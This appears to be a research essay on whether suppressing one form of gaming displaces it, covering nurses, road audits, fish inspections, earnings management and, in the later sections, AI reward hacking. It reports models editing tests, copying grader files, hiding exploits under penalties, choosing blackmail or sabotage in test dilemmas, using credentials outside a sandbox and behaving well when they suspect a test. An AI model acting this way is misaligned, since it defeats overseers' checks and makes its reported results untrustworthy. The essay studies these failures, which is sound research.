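In Udaipur, a district in Rajasthan, India, nurses under an attendance target adopted a replacement behaviour with the help of their superiors. A survey in 2002 and 2003 had found the village health centres closed 56% of the time. In February 2006 the district's chief medical officer announced that nurses who missed more than half of their monitored days in a month would lose pay for each absence, and that a second such month would mean suspension. Seva Mandir, a local charity, installed locked machines that nurses used to stamp a register three times a day.

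*Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) reports the effects of monitoring nurses at centres chosen by lottery. Among centres with one nurse, Seva Mandir monitored 33 on Mondays and left 39 unmonitored as a comparison. In a separate trial at centres with two nurses, it monitored the newer nurse three days a week at 16 centres and left 12 unmonitored. Field staff made unannounced visits and took dated photographs, so the attendance figures did not depend on the register.

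At first the scheme worked well. From May to October 2006, visitors found the nurse present at 59% of monitored single-nurse centres and 30% of the others. From November to June, the figure was 43% for both groups, and the adjusted difference shrank from 27.9 percentage points to 2.9. The effect lasted longer in the two-nurse centres, but it had also disappeared by summer 2007.

As attendance fell, the absence recorded in the register stayed about the same, but nurses had more exempt days, when they were officially working elsewhere, and more days when the machine was broken. Some machines looked as if they had been thrown at a wall. The number of official meetings had not risen, but nurses reported more "surveys" and "immunization work", which nobody could verify. Their supervisors were responsible for checking exemptions, so Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the health administration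 had undermined its own scheme. In the later months, nurses were absent much more, but few lost pay.

The attendance figures imply a displacement ratio of about one by that stage. On any working day a nurse is present, absent without an excuse, or absent with one, so if monitoring has no effect on attendance, every day it removes from unexcused absence must become an excused one. The ratio is an inference because nobody kept a register in the comparison centres, and the 2.9-point figure has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. The researchers would have reported a success if they had stopped in October 2006.

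The nurses did not make up for their monitored Mondays by staying home on other days. In the first period, attendance on unmonitored days was 23 points higher at the monitored single-nurse centres than at the others, which looks like diffusion of benefits. The target was meant to get people treated, but even in that period better attendance had no measurable effect on the number of patients who came.

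### Where only part of it moved

Village officials in Java had fewer good alternatives. A national programme gave each village money, typically about $9,000, to build a road and related works. The government raised the chance of an audit from 4% to 100% in about half the villages, according to J-PAL, a research centre that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) measured how much of the money went missing. Engineers dug samples out of each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and surveyors collected local prices and wages. Olken also built four short test roads to measure how much material builders lose without theft.

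Making audits certain cut the share of road spending that nobody could account for by 8.5 percentage points, from 27.7% to 19.2%, though one version of the analysis puts the fall at only 4.8 points. Officials could have responded by overstating prices instead of quantities, but reported prices were about right with and without audits. Gravel prices are easy to check, whereas measuring how much gravel is in a road requires digging.

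The auditors did not check who got jobs on the project, so Olken looked for replacement behaviour in hiring, using a survey of 3,386 households. About 30% of households had a member who worked on the road for pay. In audited villages, that share was 8 percentage points higher among relatives of village officials than expected from the comparison villages, and 14 points higher among relatives of the project's head.

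The extra jobs given to relatives can be roughly converted into money and compared with the fall in missing money. Unskilled labour made up about a fifth of reported road spending. About 30% of households were related to a village official and 6% to the project's head. If relatives worked the same hours at the same pay as everyone else, the extra hiring moved about 8% of the wage bill to them, or about 1.6% of road spending. That is about 0.2 times the 8.5-point fall in missing money, or 0.3 times the smaller estimate of that fall. Even this ratio probably overstates the harm that moved, because the relatives did some work for their wages. It would understate the harm if they got better-paid jobs, and Olken found signs that they did.

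Officials who expected an audit may have hired relatives because relatives are less likely to shirk, which would not be corrupt. Olken tested this explanation by looking at villagers with many social ties, who should be reliable for similar reasons, and found that audits did not clearly increase their hiring. Olken regards this result as suggestive evidence of nepotism, not proof.

Fish sellers in Chile had a more direct replacement. Every September, the government bans the sale of hake, a popular and overfished species, while it breeds. The sellers move between street markets in fixed groups, or circuits. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) assigned 83 of 106 circuits by lottery to regular inspections in September 2015, with a $200 fine for selling hake, about two weeks' earnings. Trained shoppers posing as ordinary customers then tried to buy hake on about 900 visits.

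Inspections cut the share of stalls openly selling fresh hake by 17.8 percentage points, relative to circuits with neither inspections nor a publicity campaign. When the shoppers also counted hake that sellers had hidden or put on ice, the fall was 13.0 points and could be due to chance. Some sellers kept the fish in a cooler behind the stall. Others claimed they had frozen it in August, before the ban, and inspectors tended to accept this. Many of these sellers told the shoppers the fish was fresh, and stalls without freezers were, if anything, more likely to offer supposedly frozen hake.

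The two estimates differ by 4.8 points, which gives a ratio of 0.27. A direct count gives a higher ratio. After inspections began, about 7% of sellers in the inspected circuits offered supposedly frozen hake and 3% hid hake, while no sellers did either in comparison markets far from an inspected one. A rise of 10 points would make the ratio nearly 0.6. The lower ratio comes from comparing changes over time and the higher one from comparing levels after inspections began, and the sample is too small to choose between them.

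Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also checked whether hake had moved to uninspected markets. They found no more hake in markets that were near inspected ones, shared suppliers with them, or had sellers who knew sellers there. The estimates were slightly negative but imprecise.

### Accounting adjustments and business decisions after 2002

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened the monitoring of company accounts in the United States, which made it a natural test of Ewert and Wagenhofer's prediction that tighter accounting rules increase real earnings management. According to *Accounting conservatism and the limits to earnings management* (García Lara, García Osma and Penalva, 2015), Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) compared the years before and after the Act and found that manipulation through accounting estimates fell, while manipulation through real business decisions rose. Cohen and colleagues suggested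 that managers preferred to use real decisions because outsiders find them harder to detect or question, even though they can cost the firm more.

This is the best-known example of displacement in business, but the study design is weaker than in the field experiments. The Act applied to listed companies generally, so the main comparison is with earlier years. The Act also followed a recession and a series of accounting scandals, either of which could have changed how firms spent money and kept their books.

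Measurement is a bigger problem. Nobody can count the decisions that managers made only to improve the figures. Researchers instead estimate what a firm would normally do and treat the rest as manipulation. For example, Pham and Duong (2025), in *Substitution between Accrual and Real Earnings Management*, use a standard equation for a firm's normal cash flow,

$$\frac{CFO_t}{A_{t-1}} = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1\frac{1}{A_{t-1}} + \alpha_2\frac{REV_t}{A_{t-1}} + \alpha_3\frac{\Delta REV_t}{A_{t-1}} + \epsilon_t.$$

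Here $CFO$ is cash from operations, $A$ is total assets, $REV$ is sales, $\Delta REV$ is the change in sales, and the leftover term $\epsilon$ is the abnormal part. A firm will have less cash than its sales predict if it offers deep discounts in December to raise this year's sales, or if it cuts prices because a competitor has done so.

Gerakos, Rabe and Resutek (2025), in *Distinguishing accruals-based from real-based earnings management*, name Cohen, Dey and Lys's study among those whose conclusions depend on how well each measure captures the kind of manipulation it is meant to. If one measure is better than the other, an apparent shift between the two kinds of manipulation may partly reflect that difference. They also cite the accounting scholar Ray Ball, who doubts more generally that academics can detect widespread manipulation from public data when auditors with much better information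 apparently can't.

Gerakos and colleagues' own method uses the following year's earnings to distinguish accounting manipulation from real manipulation. If a firm understates its bad debts this year, it has to recognise them later, and the correction appears in the accounting part of its earnings. If it cuts advertising, it loses sales, and the damage appears mostly in the cash part. They applied this method to firms whose profits had risen slightly without any growth in sales, and the best fit was 65% accounting manipulation and 35% real. Among firms that met or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts for the fourth quarter, they found only accounting manipulation, perhaps because a few weeks is too short to change how a business runs.

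These results indicate that both kinds exist and that researchers can sometimes tell them apart, but they don't show whether the mix changed in 2002. Other studies find less switching than the usual account of Sarbanes–Oxley suggests. García Lara and colleagues studied American firms from 1991 onwards. They compared cautious firms, which demand stronger proof before recording gains than before recording losses, with less cautious ones. The cautious firms did less accounting manipulation and more real manipulation, but were less likely overall to be suspected of manipulating earnings to reach a benchmark. They call the displacement moderate. This is an association across firms, and nobody had imposed the caution on them.

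Pham and Duong studied companies newly listed in Vietnam between 2009 and 2019. Better auditors seemed to restrain accounting manipulation but not the manipulation of real business decisions. Once Pham and Duong took audit quality and local corruption into account, they found limited evidence that firms substituted one for the other. They also found that managers adjusted the accounts after the year ended, when they could see what their real decisions had achieved. A manager who expects a strict auditor therefore has to manipulate real decisions during the year, before knowing how large the shortfall will be.

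### The ratios side by side

The table lists the estimates. The ratios for Indonesia and Chile are rough calculations from the published results, and the ratio for the nurses is the inference explained above.

| Setting | Policed behaviour | Replacement | Compared with | Displacement ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippine customs | Shipments of $500 to $5,000, down 1.7 points of imports | Goods sent to duty-free zones, up 2.7 points | Imports from other countries | 1.6, but one or less is possible |
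| Ecuadorian company tax | Hidden revenue, down $1 | Reported costs, up $0.96 | The same tax returns before correction | 0.96 at most, among firms that responded |
| Nurses in Udaipur | Unexcused absence | Exempt days and broken machines | Unmonitored centres, by lottery | Low for six months, then about 1 |
| Indonesian village roads | Missing money, down 8.5 points of spending | Jobs for relatives, up 8 to 14 points | Villages without certain audits, by lottery | About 0.2 in money |
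| Chilean fish inspections | Stalls openly selling fresh hake, down 17.8 points | Stalls with hidden or "frozen" hake, up 5 to 10 points | Circuits without inspections, by lottery | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| US earnings after 2002 | Accounting manipulation, down | Real manipulation, up | Earlier years | None, because the two measures lack a common unit |

These ratios count only the replacements that researchers looked for, so the true ones could be higher. But the settings studied are probably more prone to displacement than most, because researchers can plan a study like this only where they can name a likely replacement in advance, and displacement is likely where there is an obvious replacement. Yang notes that most earlier studies of crime had found little or no displacement. The ratios in the table show that displacement can be nearly complete, but their average would not be a good estimate of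 displacement for a typical target.

### What went with low displacement

In the three settings with the highest ratios, the authority checked one thing and left a close substitute almost unchecked. Philippine inspectors did not examine goods bound for the zones, Ecuador's tax authority could verify sales much better than costs, and nobody independent verified the nurses' exempt days. Broader coverage should help in such cases. Carrillo and colleagues expect outside information about firms to become more useful as it covers more transactions and as authorities get better at checking the rest of the tax return. New York's exam results are consistent with this, since score inflation disappeared when all papers were marked centrally instead of at the pupils' own schools. But broader coverage has to justify its expense. The Philippines extended inspections to shipments so small that the fee could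 be almost half their value, and still did not inspect goods bound for the zones.

The value of the alternatives also mattered. Officials in Java could hire relatives, but the relatives' wages were a poor substitute for stolen money, and overcharging for gravel was too easy to spot. For the largest Philippine importers, the alternative was better than the old method once they had paid to set it up.

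The evidence is strongest for unpredictable checks, because the Chilean trial assigned inspection schedules by lottery. Inspectors visited some circuits on the same days every week and others on changing days. Predictable visits cut sales of hake in any form by 6.0 points and unpredictable visits by 19.2, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Sellers on predictable schedules seem to have sold more at the markets inspectors skipped, although this finding relies on choices the inspectors made themselves.

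More frequent visits did not reduce sales further. One visit a week reduced sales by 16.2 points, and two visits reduced them by 7.0. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it fits Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model, in which sellers learn from each visit what inspectors overlook. By the fourth visit, nearly every seller who still offered hake was hiding it or keeping it on ice.

It also mattered who applied the penalties. Seva Mandir had already used strict monitoring on the teachers in its own village schools, where the absence rate was 40%. *Monitoring Works* (Duflo and Hanna, 2005) tested a scheme that tied their pay to attendance. According to Banerjee and colleagues, teacher absence halved. *Encouraging Teacher Attendance through Monitoring with Cameras in Rural India*, a summary by Innovations for Poverty Action, reports that pupils got about 30% more days of teaching and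 scored higher on tests. The attendance target was meant to improve learning, so the higher scores show that teachers did more than turn up for the camera. The charity ran these schools, whereas it could only pass the nurses' records to officials who were under pressure from the nurses. J-PAL concludes that supervisors quickly undermine an incentive scheme if they have any discretion over how to apply it. The two groups differed in other ways too, since many of the nurses had tenured government jobs and the teachers worked in informal schools.

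The lowest ratio came from a campaign aimed at buyers rather than sellers. In some Chilean towns, again chosen by lottery, the government used letters, flyers and posters to ask people not to buy hake in September. Where there were no inspections, the campaign cut open sales of fresh hake by 13.3 points and sales in any form by 13.1, so almost no sales shifted to other forms. No seller in those markets hid or froze fish. The campaign reduced demand for hake, whereas inspections left it largely in place and made one way of meeting it riskier. A ministry would find this hard to copy with a performance target. The equivalent would be to reward good figures less, which would also give managers less reason to improve the service honestly.

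## AI models whose visible exploits were penalised or patched

Researchers can in principle measure displacement more exactly in AI models than among nurses or fish sellers, because they can train the same model with and without a penalty.

In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error. A language model, for example, might write several answers to a problem, and an automatic scorer gives each one a number, called the reward. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Reward hacking* is earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for how little clutter is visible and may learn to hide things in the wrong cupboards and under tables. A *patch* closes one such exploit, for instance by making the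 robot's cameras cover the cupboards, and leaves the rest of the scoring rule unchanged.

### A patch after every exploit

The experiment that most resembles a regulator chasing loopholes comes from Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built 72 simulated rule systems, covering matters such as finance, healthcare and immigration. For 32 of them they took real regulations whose loopholes the authorities had later closed, and removed the amendments. Another 20 were invented institutions with planted loopholes, and the last 20 were the same institutions moved to fictional worlds. Training ran in rounds:

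1. The model reads the regulation, the scoring rules and all the patches so far, then writes several plans in ordinary language.
2. A second AI model, which stays the same throughout, translates each plan into actions, works out their consequences and scores the outcome.
3. The training procedure turns the scores into rewards and adjusts the first model.
4. Each successful exploit becomes a written patch, which the model sees in the next round.

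No one instructed the model to look for loopholes, and it had no access to the list of possible actions or the rules the simulator used to determine outcomes.

The reward for a plan was

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the plan breaks a patch or is malformed,} \\ 0.5 + q & \text{if it is valid but does not beat the best score so far,} \\ 1 + q & \text{if it beats the best score so far,} \end{cases}$$

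where $q$ runs from 0 to 1 according to the plan's rank among the valid plans in its group. Suppose the model writes four plans. One repeats a patched exploit, two are valid but unremarkable, and one sets a new record. If the three valid plans have $q$ values of 0, 0.5 and 1, the rewards are 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. Training compares each reward with the group's average of 0.875, so it makes the first two plans less likely, the third slightly more likely and the record-breaker much more likely.

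The experiment's design encourages new exploits, because an old exploit earns nothing once it is patched and beating the previous best score earns a bonus. An honest plan can also earn the bonus, but only by outscoring the best exploit so far. Few real institutions reward people for outdoing the last exploit they caught, so the experiment probably overstates how strongly patching alone would drive a search for new loopholes.

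On the real regulations, the trained model's plans exploited an average of 61% of the gaps that historical amendments had closed. An AI judge decided whether a plan exploited a given gap, and it agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 cases. In an environment about airline tickets, one plan combined enough tricks to exploit nine of the ten gaps. One of the tricks was hidden-city ticketing, in which a traveller books a cheaper flight that stops at their real destination, then skips the last leg.

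The 61% is only seven points above the 54% that Liu and colleagues recovered by sampling the untrained model as many times, with no patches. The model had probably read about many of these loopholes, since they are public record. The invented institutions are a better test of discovery. Training recovered about 52% of the planted loopholes in each set, which was more than the 44% from sampling the untrained model in one set but less than the 61% in the other.

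Memory could also explain why the order of the patches resembled the history of real regulation. In an environment based on the Hatch–Waxman Act, an American law on generic medicines, the first patch stopped drug companies from obtaining several 30-month delays against one competitor, as Congress did in 2003. The next patches limited payments to competitors for staying off the market, a practice the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. Later patches dealt with minor changes to a drug that prolong its protection. Bills to reform this practice had still not passed in 2026. Liu and colleagues describe this ordering as a tendency rather than a guarantee.

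These results don't give a displacement ratio, because the comparison methods included untrained models with and without patches but no model trained without patches. A model trained for as long under the original rules might have found as many exploits. The patches alone don't seem to have prompted much discovery, since an untrained model given the growing list of patches recovered only 43% of the amendments, fewer than an untrained model given no patches.

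### Heavier penalties and longer runs

Liu and colleagues also tested whether larger penalties would stop the exploitation. Each environment deducted points for bad outcomes. In the social media environment, for example, the model lost 10 points for a removed post and 100 for a suspended account. The researchers multiplied these deductions by factors from 0 to 20. Heavier penalties delayed the first successful exploit, but the share of amendments that the model recovered hardly changed. Adjustments to the training procedure had little more effect. In three environments where the model normally recovered 70% of the amendments, the most effective adjustment, which made the model's output less varied, reduced this to 57%.

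The deductions applied only when a plan was caught and led to a suspension, so a plan that exploited a loophole without causing one lost nothing, however large the penalty. The result is therefore good evidence that penalising some bad outcomes more heavily still leaves other exploits rewarded, but it is poor evidence about the effect of penalising the exploit itself.

For five of the real regulations, the researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100.

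| Simulated rules | Different exploits found | Patches at the end | Round with the best score (first round = 0) | Pass rate in the last round | Amendments recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% | 70% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% | 80% |

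The model kept finding exploits throughout, although the count is a running total and can only rise. In most environments, scores peaked early and then declined. The best score for airline tickets came in the first round and the best for credit cards in the second. If a pass means that a plan complied with every patch, then by the end the patches excluded nearly every plan the model wrote. Patching evidently made exploitation less rewarding but did not stop it.

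For both drug patents and credit cards, many of the later plans kept the old mechanism and changed the wording to sound more compliant. Liu and colleagues blame the patches, which often restricted the result that earned points rather than the method that produced it. Similarly, a GP practice ordered to allow advance booking can comply by offering two token slots. Where the mechanism survived, the original exploit had not really stopped, so its reworded version should not be counted as displacement.

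### Penalties on the exploit itself

The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which used a much simpler task, an arithmetic game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model could edit both the file containing the problem and the file containing the test that checked its answer. It could earn the reward by solving the problem, changing it to an easier one or altering the test so that any answer passed. The researchers could check the arithmetic independently, so they knew exactly how often a passing answer was wrong.

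Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to exploit the files and six got better at arithmetic. The researchers then trained the resistant models on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model before repeating the reinforcement learning. In roughly 1.2% of those examples, the stronger model had tampered with the files when it could not find a solution. Several of the resistant models then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated the most, on 96% of problems in the final evaluation.

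Khalifa and colleagues tried several remedies on that model:

| Remedy | Cheating | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| A strict instruction not to alter the test | Below 20% | Fell to zero |
| A milder instruction | Below 20% | Levelled off near 40% |
| Permission to cheat during training, withdrawn afterwards | Below 20% | Fell early, then partly recovered |
| A penalty for each detected cheat | Below 20% | Recovered and kept improving |
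| Removing the cheating examples before training | Near zero throughout | About 78%, the highest |

Under the strict instruction, the model stopped solving problems altogether, though a researcher who counted only cheating would have judged the instruction a success. Penalties and filtering worked much better because the model went back to doing the arithmetic.

The penalties worked even though they left some reward for cheating. A correct solution earned 1, a failure earned 0 and a detected cheat earned $1-p$, where the penalty $p$ was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. If the model can solve a share $s$ of the problems, always trying honestly earns $s$ on average and always cheating earns $1-p$. Honesty pays better when

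$$s > 1-p.$$

With the smallest penalty, the model must be able to solve more than 75% of the problems before honesty is the better choice, while with the largest, 25% is enough. This fits the finding that larger penalties suppressed cheating more. Some incentive to cheat remained at all of these penalties, because a model that solved what it could and cheated on the rest would have earned more than a wholly honest one.

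The model had no unpenalised exploit to switch to, because every way of cheating at this task involved editing a file, which a simple before-and-after comparison would reveal. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always altered the test, while a smaller related model that had learned to cheat without the preliminary examples always altered the problem, and the penalty covered both. Liu and colleagues left most of the possible exploits unpenalised, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

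Khalifa and colleagues also tested the trained models on tasks that the penalty had not covered. These were ordinary programming problems from a public test called HumanEval, where a model could cheat by writing the expected answers into its program. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 38% of its passing programs when the original training had no penalty, and in 15% when it had increasing penalties. On a harder set of problems, the rate fell from 14% to 3%. The penalty on one kind of cheating had reduced another kind, which corresponds to Guerette's diffusion of benefits and a ratio below zero. The HumanEval rate was still higher than the 3% measured before any of the training.

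These remedies were tested on a single fairly small model, with a detector guaranteed to catch every exploit. Measuring displacement directly would require penalising edits to the test but not edits to the problem, and then counting both. The experiment could reuse the same files and would take little effort.

### Environments with fewer openings

Developers can also close off exploits by changing the environment a model works in. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models office-like computing jobs, such as searching logs or building a small statistical model. Each job had an honest solution, but careless setup of a kind found in many public tests also left shortcuts. In one job, a model that was supposed to search a large log for certain records instead copied the answers from a precomputed file intended for the grader.

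Thaman then removed access to such files, protected the grading code, checked each step and varied the intermediate results. Averaged over all the models, the share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. The share of jobs completed correctly hardly changed, going from 83.2% to 82.8%. In the log job, the model that had copied the answers solved the problem properly once the file was gone.

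The 0.8% figure covers six categories of exploit, so it includes any shift from one category to another. Stricter protection of the grading process alone cut the total by 41.5%, and restricting file access alone cut it by 36.9%. The total would not have fallen if models had replaced each blocked exploit with another. The figure excludes exploits outside the six categories, though a manual check of 50 runs that the detector had passed as clean found none.

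However, Thaman did not train the models in the safer environment. Their parameters stayed the same, so the comparison measures how a model behaves when some opportunities disappear, not what it would learn over thousands of further attempts. Liu and colleagues did allow that learning, and their model continued to find new exploits. Thaman expects this kind of protection to bring diminishing returns as models improve, unless test designers keep improving the tests too.

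Models also exploited shortcuts more often when the honest solution was harder. In harder versions of the same jobs, models that succeeded honestly needed a median of 23 steps instead of 12, while the available shortcuts stayed the same. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, including from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3 and from zero to 1.8% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The increase for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is too small to mean much alone, but chance is unlikely to explain a rise in every model. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may find either the jobs or the shortcuts easier.

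Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four open models on hard programming problems and rewarded them for passing a test that could be fooled. Instructions that prohibited cheating delayed and reduced it but did not prevent it in any of the four. The models solved almost none of the problems genuinely, so cheating was nearly their only way to earn the reward. In Countdown, the models could do the arithmetic, which may be why penalties there led to honest work.

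Policing may also make some cheating less visible. Hu and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which penalties for disclosing an exploit led models to conceal it.

### A better score on one test

Besides models finding other ways to earn the same reward, developers worry that training will correct misbehaviour only in the situations they test. They are partly concerned that reward hacking spreads. According to Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that models which learned to exploit programming tasks could go on to misbehave much more broadly, for example by cooperating with malicious users.

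The clearest evidence that safety training can work in one setting but not another comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas. In these dilemmas, the model acted as an agent with tools such as email and could reach its assigned goal by unethical means. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations without tools. That had been enough when people used models mostly for conversation, but it did not carry over reliably when the model acted as an agent.

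Kutasov and colleagues first trained on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant faced dilemmas like those in three tests and declined the unethical option. Average misbehaviour on the tests fell from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the ethical reasons for declining, misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

But this training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits of a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider such a remedy risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on dilemmas like those in the tests, hardly ever chose blackmail, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the later 4.6 models.

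Kutasov and colleagues found that when blackmail fell, misbehaviour elsewhere did not fall too. They did not find that it rose, so this is not displacement, and the displacement ratio would be about zero. But the test became less useful, because developers could no longer infer much about the model's behaviour elsewhere from a low score. Courty and Marschke looked for the same loss of correlation in job-training figures.

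Other training did carry over. In one set of conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice, so the model never had to resist temptation itself. Training on these conversations reduced misbehaviour on the tests about as much as the best test-like examples did, with roughly one twenty-eighth as much text. It also improved results on the wider audit. The quality of the advice also mattered. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, misbehaviour was still 19%.

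In another experiment, training on documents about those principles and on stories about AI systems that behaved well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues think such material helps because it conveys the reasons for good behaviour, whereas examples alone may teach only how to behave in a particular kind of scenario.

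Fixes aimed at a narrow target sometimes work beyond it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI systems devise training methods against ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced the faults on the benchmarks they were aimed at, on a held-out benchmark, and in longer audits. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. All ten faults already had public benchmarks, so they may be easier to define and fix than most.

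### Training that changed only what the model professed

Jose and Stastny tried to stop a model from associating cheating with other bad conduct, so that learning to cheat would not encourage that conduct. Before the model learned to cheat, they trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable and useful for finding flaws in tests. The model then expressed the intended beliefs on every check. It described reward hacking favourably, kept to that view when challenged and approved of its own cheating answers.

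The researchers then trained the model that had seen the documents on programming problems with incorrect tests, where it learned to cheat almost every time. Its average score for misbehaviour on other tasks ended between 0.37 and 0.55 in different runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had the same training but had never seen the documents. The documents were meant to stop cheating from spreading to other misbehaviour, but they apparently made it worse. A plain instruction during training that cheating was acceptable in this case did prevent the spread, even though its message was much the same as that of the documents.

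Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the link they were meant to break, between cheating and misconduct. The documents also caused some misbehaviour on one of the tests before any cheating began, but the result holds without that test. When the researchers used documents to create a new link, between cheating and certain ethical opinions, later training did bring out those opinions. Documents may therefore be better at adding a link than at removing one, at least in the one model they studied.

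Other work on this kind of training has also had mixed results. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that training a model on documents about its intended principles changed how it generalised from identical later training, and they used this to reduce misconduct by models acting as agents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects of training on documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AI did not extend to more realistic tests, and tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason.

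Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape the character of Anthropic's model, Claude, often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

### Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test

Anthropic's newest large model, Claude Mythos 5.2, raises a problem similar to the one hospital inspectors faced in the 2000s. It was released in November 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes it as the same underlying model as the publicly available Fable 5.2, which has stronger safeguards. In one test, the model worked in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, that the testers had deliberately weakened. According to Help Net Security, it used files or credentials from outside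 the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for an earlier model, Mythos 5.

Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic acknowledges makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model can suspect this without saying so, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a separate set of audits in which investigators examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity as well as its words. In 43% of the audit transcripts, they found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. The share was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

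The low rate of sandbox violations could be a real improvement, or training may have taught the model to behave well when a situation looks like a test, much as A&E departments brought in extra staff for the weeks when the government measured them. A resulting rise in violations during ordinary use would be displacement from tested settings to untested ones, but no published count is available to check for this.

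The Opus 5.5 results are weak evidence that the improvement is real. In the audits, Opus 5.5 showed less awareness of being tested than Mythos 5.2, yet its rate of sandbox violations was almost the same, at 3.3%. If only suspicion of being tested kept the rate down, Opus 5.5 would probably have committed noticeably more violations. But the audits and the sandbox test used different situations, and a model may be more suspicious in one than in the other.

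cheema objects that Anthropic reported how often the model suspected a test but not how far, or in which direction, the suspicion changed what it did. The company had named the general difficulty before Mythos 5.2 came out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists among the limits of its own assessment that models may be aware of tests more often than it believes, and that some misbehaviour may appear only in contexts that are hard to find.

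Counting how often models say they suspect a test will become less useful if they write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey notes that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A more informative measure would compare the number of violations by the same model on matched tasks, some that look like tests and some that look like ordinary work.

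## How far a trained AI model resembles a manager under targets

The comparison between AI models and managers rests on an argument about any agent that works for a score:

1. The score still pays after the policing.
2. The agent can raise it by means other than honest work.
3. The overseer sees only some of those means.
4. The agent can find others that the overseer doesn't see.
5. So when the overseer suppresses the visible gaming, it moves out of sight, and the overseer wrongly concludes that it has gone.

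The first four statements can be true even if the fifth is false. The hospital manager who earned a payment for each patient had a second way to game her figure, but she let the figure fall when auditors made falsification harder. The argument therefore also needs the premise that, once the overseer has blocked the visible method, a hidden one is worth more to the agent than honest work or a lower score.

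### The premises one by one

The first premise nearly always holds for managers, because an audit or a rule change leaves the target in force, and it holds for models while training continues. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a model's reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour, with an employment contract. Contracts have gaps because the people who draft them can't foresee every situation, afford to write everything down, or enforce terms that nobody can verify. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. For example, OpenAI once rewarded a program for the points it earned in a boat-racing game, and the program circled the targets that gave points without ever finishing the race. Changing the reward function to prevent this would still leave its other gaps open.

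They also apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's lesson about the teacher to AI. A developer can easily reward a driverless car for arriving quickly, but not for letting other drivers merge, so the developer may do better to weaken the underlying incentive by rewarding speed less than it could.

The second premise depends on the workplace. The nurses in Udaipur could claim exempt days, while the model in the arithmetic game could cheat only by editing files, which the penalty covered. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) describes training in which a model had both honest and dishonest ways to earn more reward. In one task the reward counted verified work. The trained model did more verified work, partly by using resources without permission, like the Soviet textile factory that met its plan with forbidden equipment. In another task the reward depended on reports of repairs. The model misreported them,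 and the reported score approached its maximum while the actual repairs got worse.

The third premise is weaker for models in one respect, since a developer can record every command a model runs and often read its written reasoning, while a ministry sees little of what happens in a hospital each day. But the developer still has to recognise gaming in the record, which is difficult when the work is hard to check. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes the misalignment of current models mainly to poor grading of such work. A developer who has only a good score has as much trouble interpreting it as a ministry has deciding which of Bevan and Hood's four situations produced a good A&E figure.

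On the fourth premise, managers rely on local knowledge, and models in training rely on very large numbers of attempts. Manheim and Garrabrant help to separate what a model finds by gaming from other ways a score can go wrong. They distinguish four kinds of Goodhart failure:

- *Regressional*: choosing the highest scores also selects for errors in the measure.
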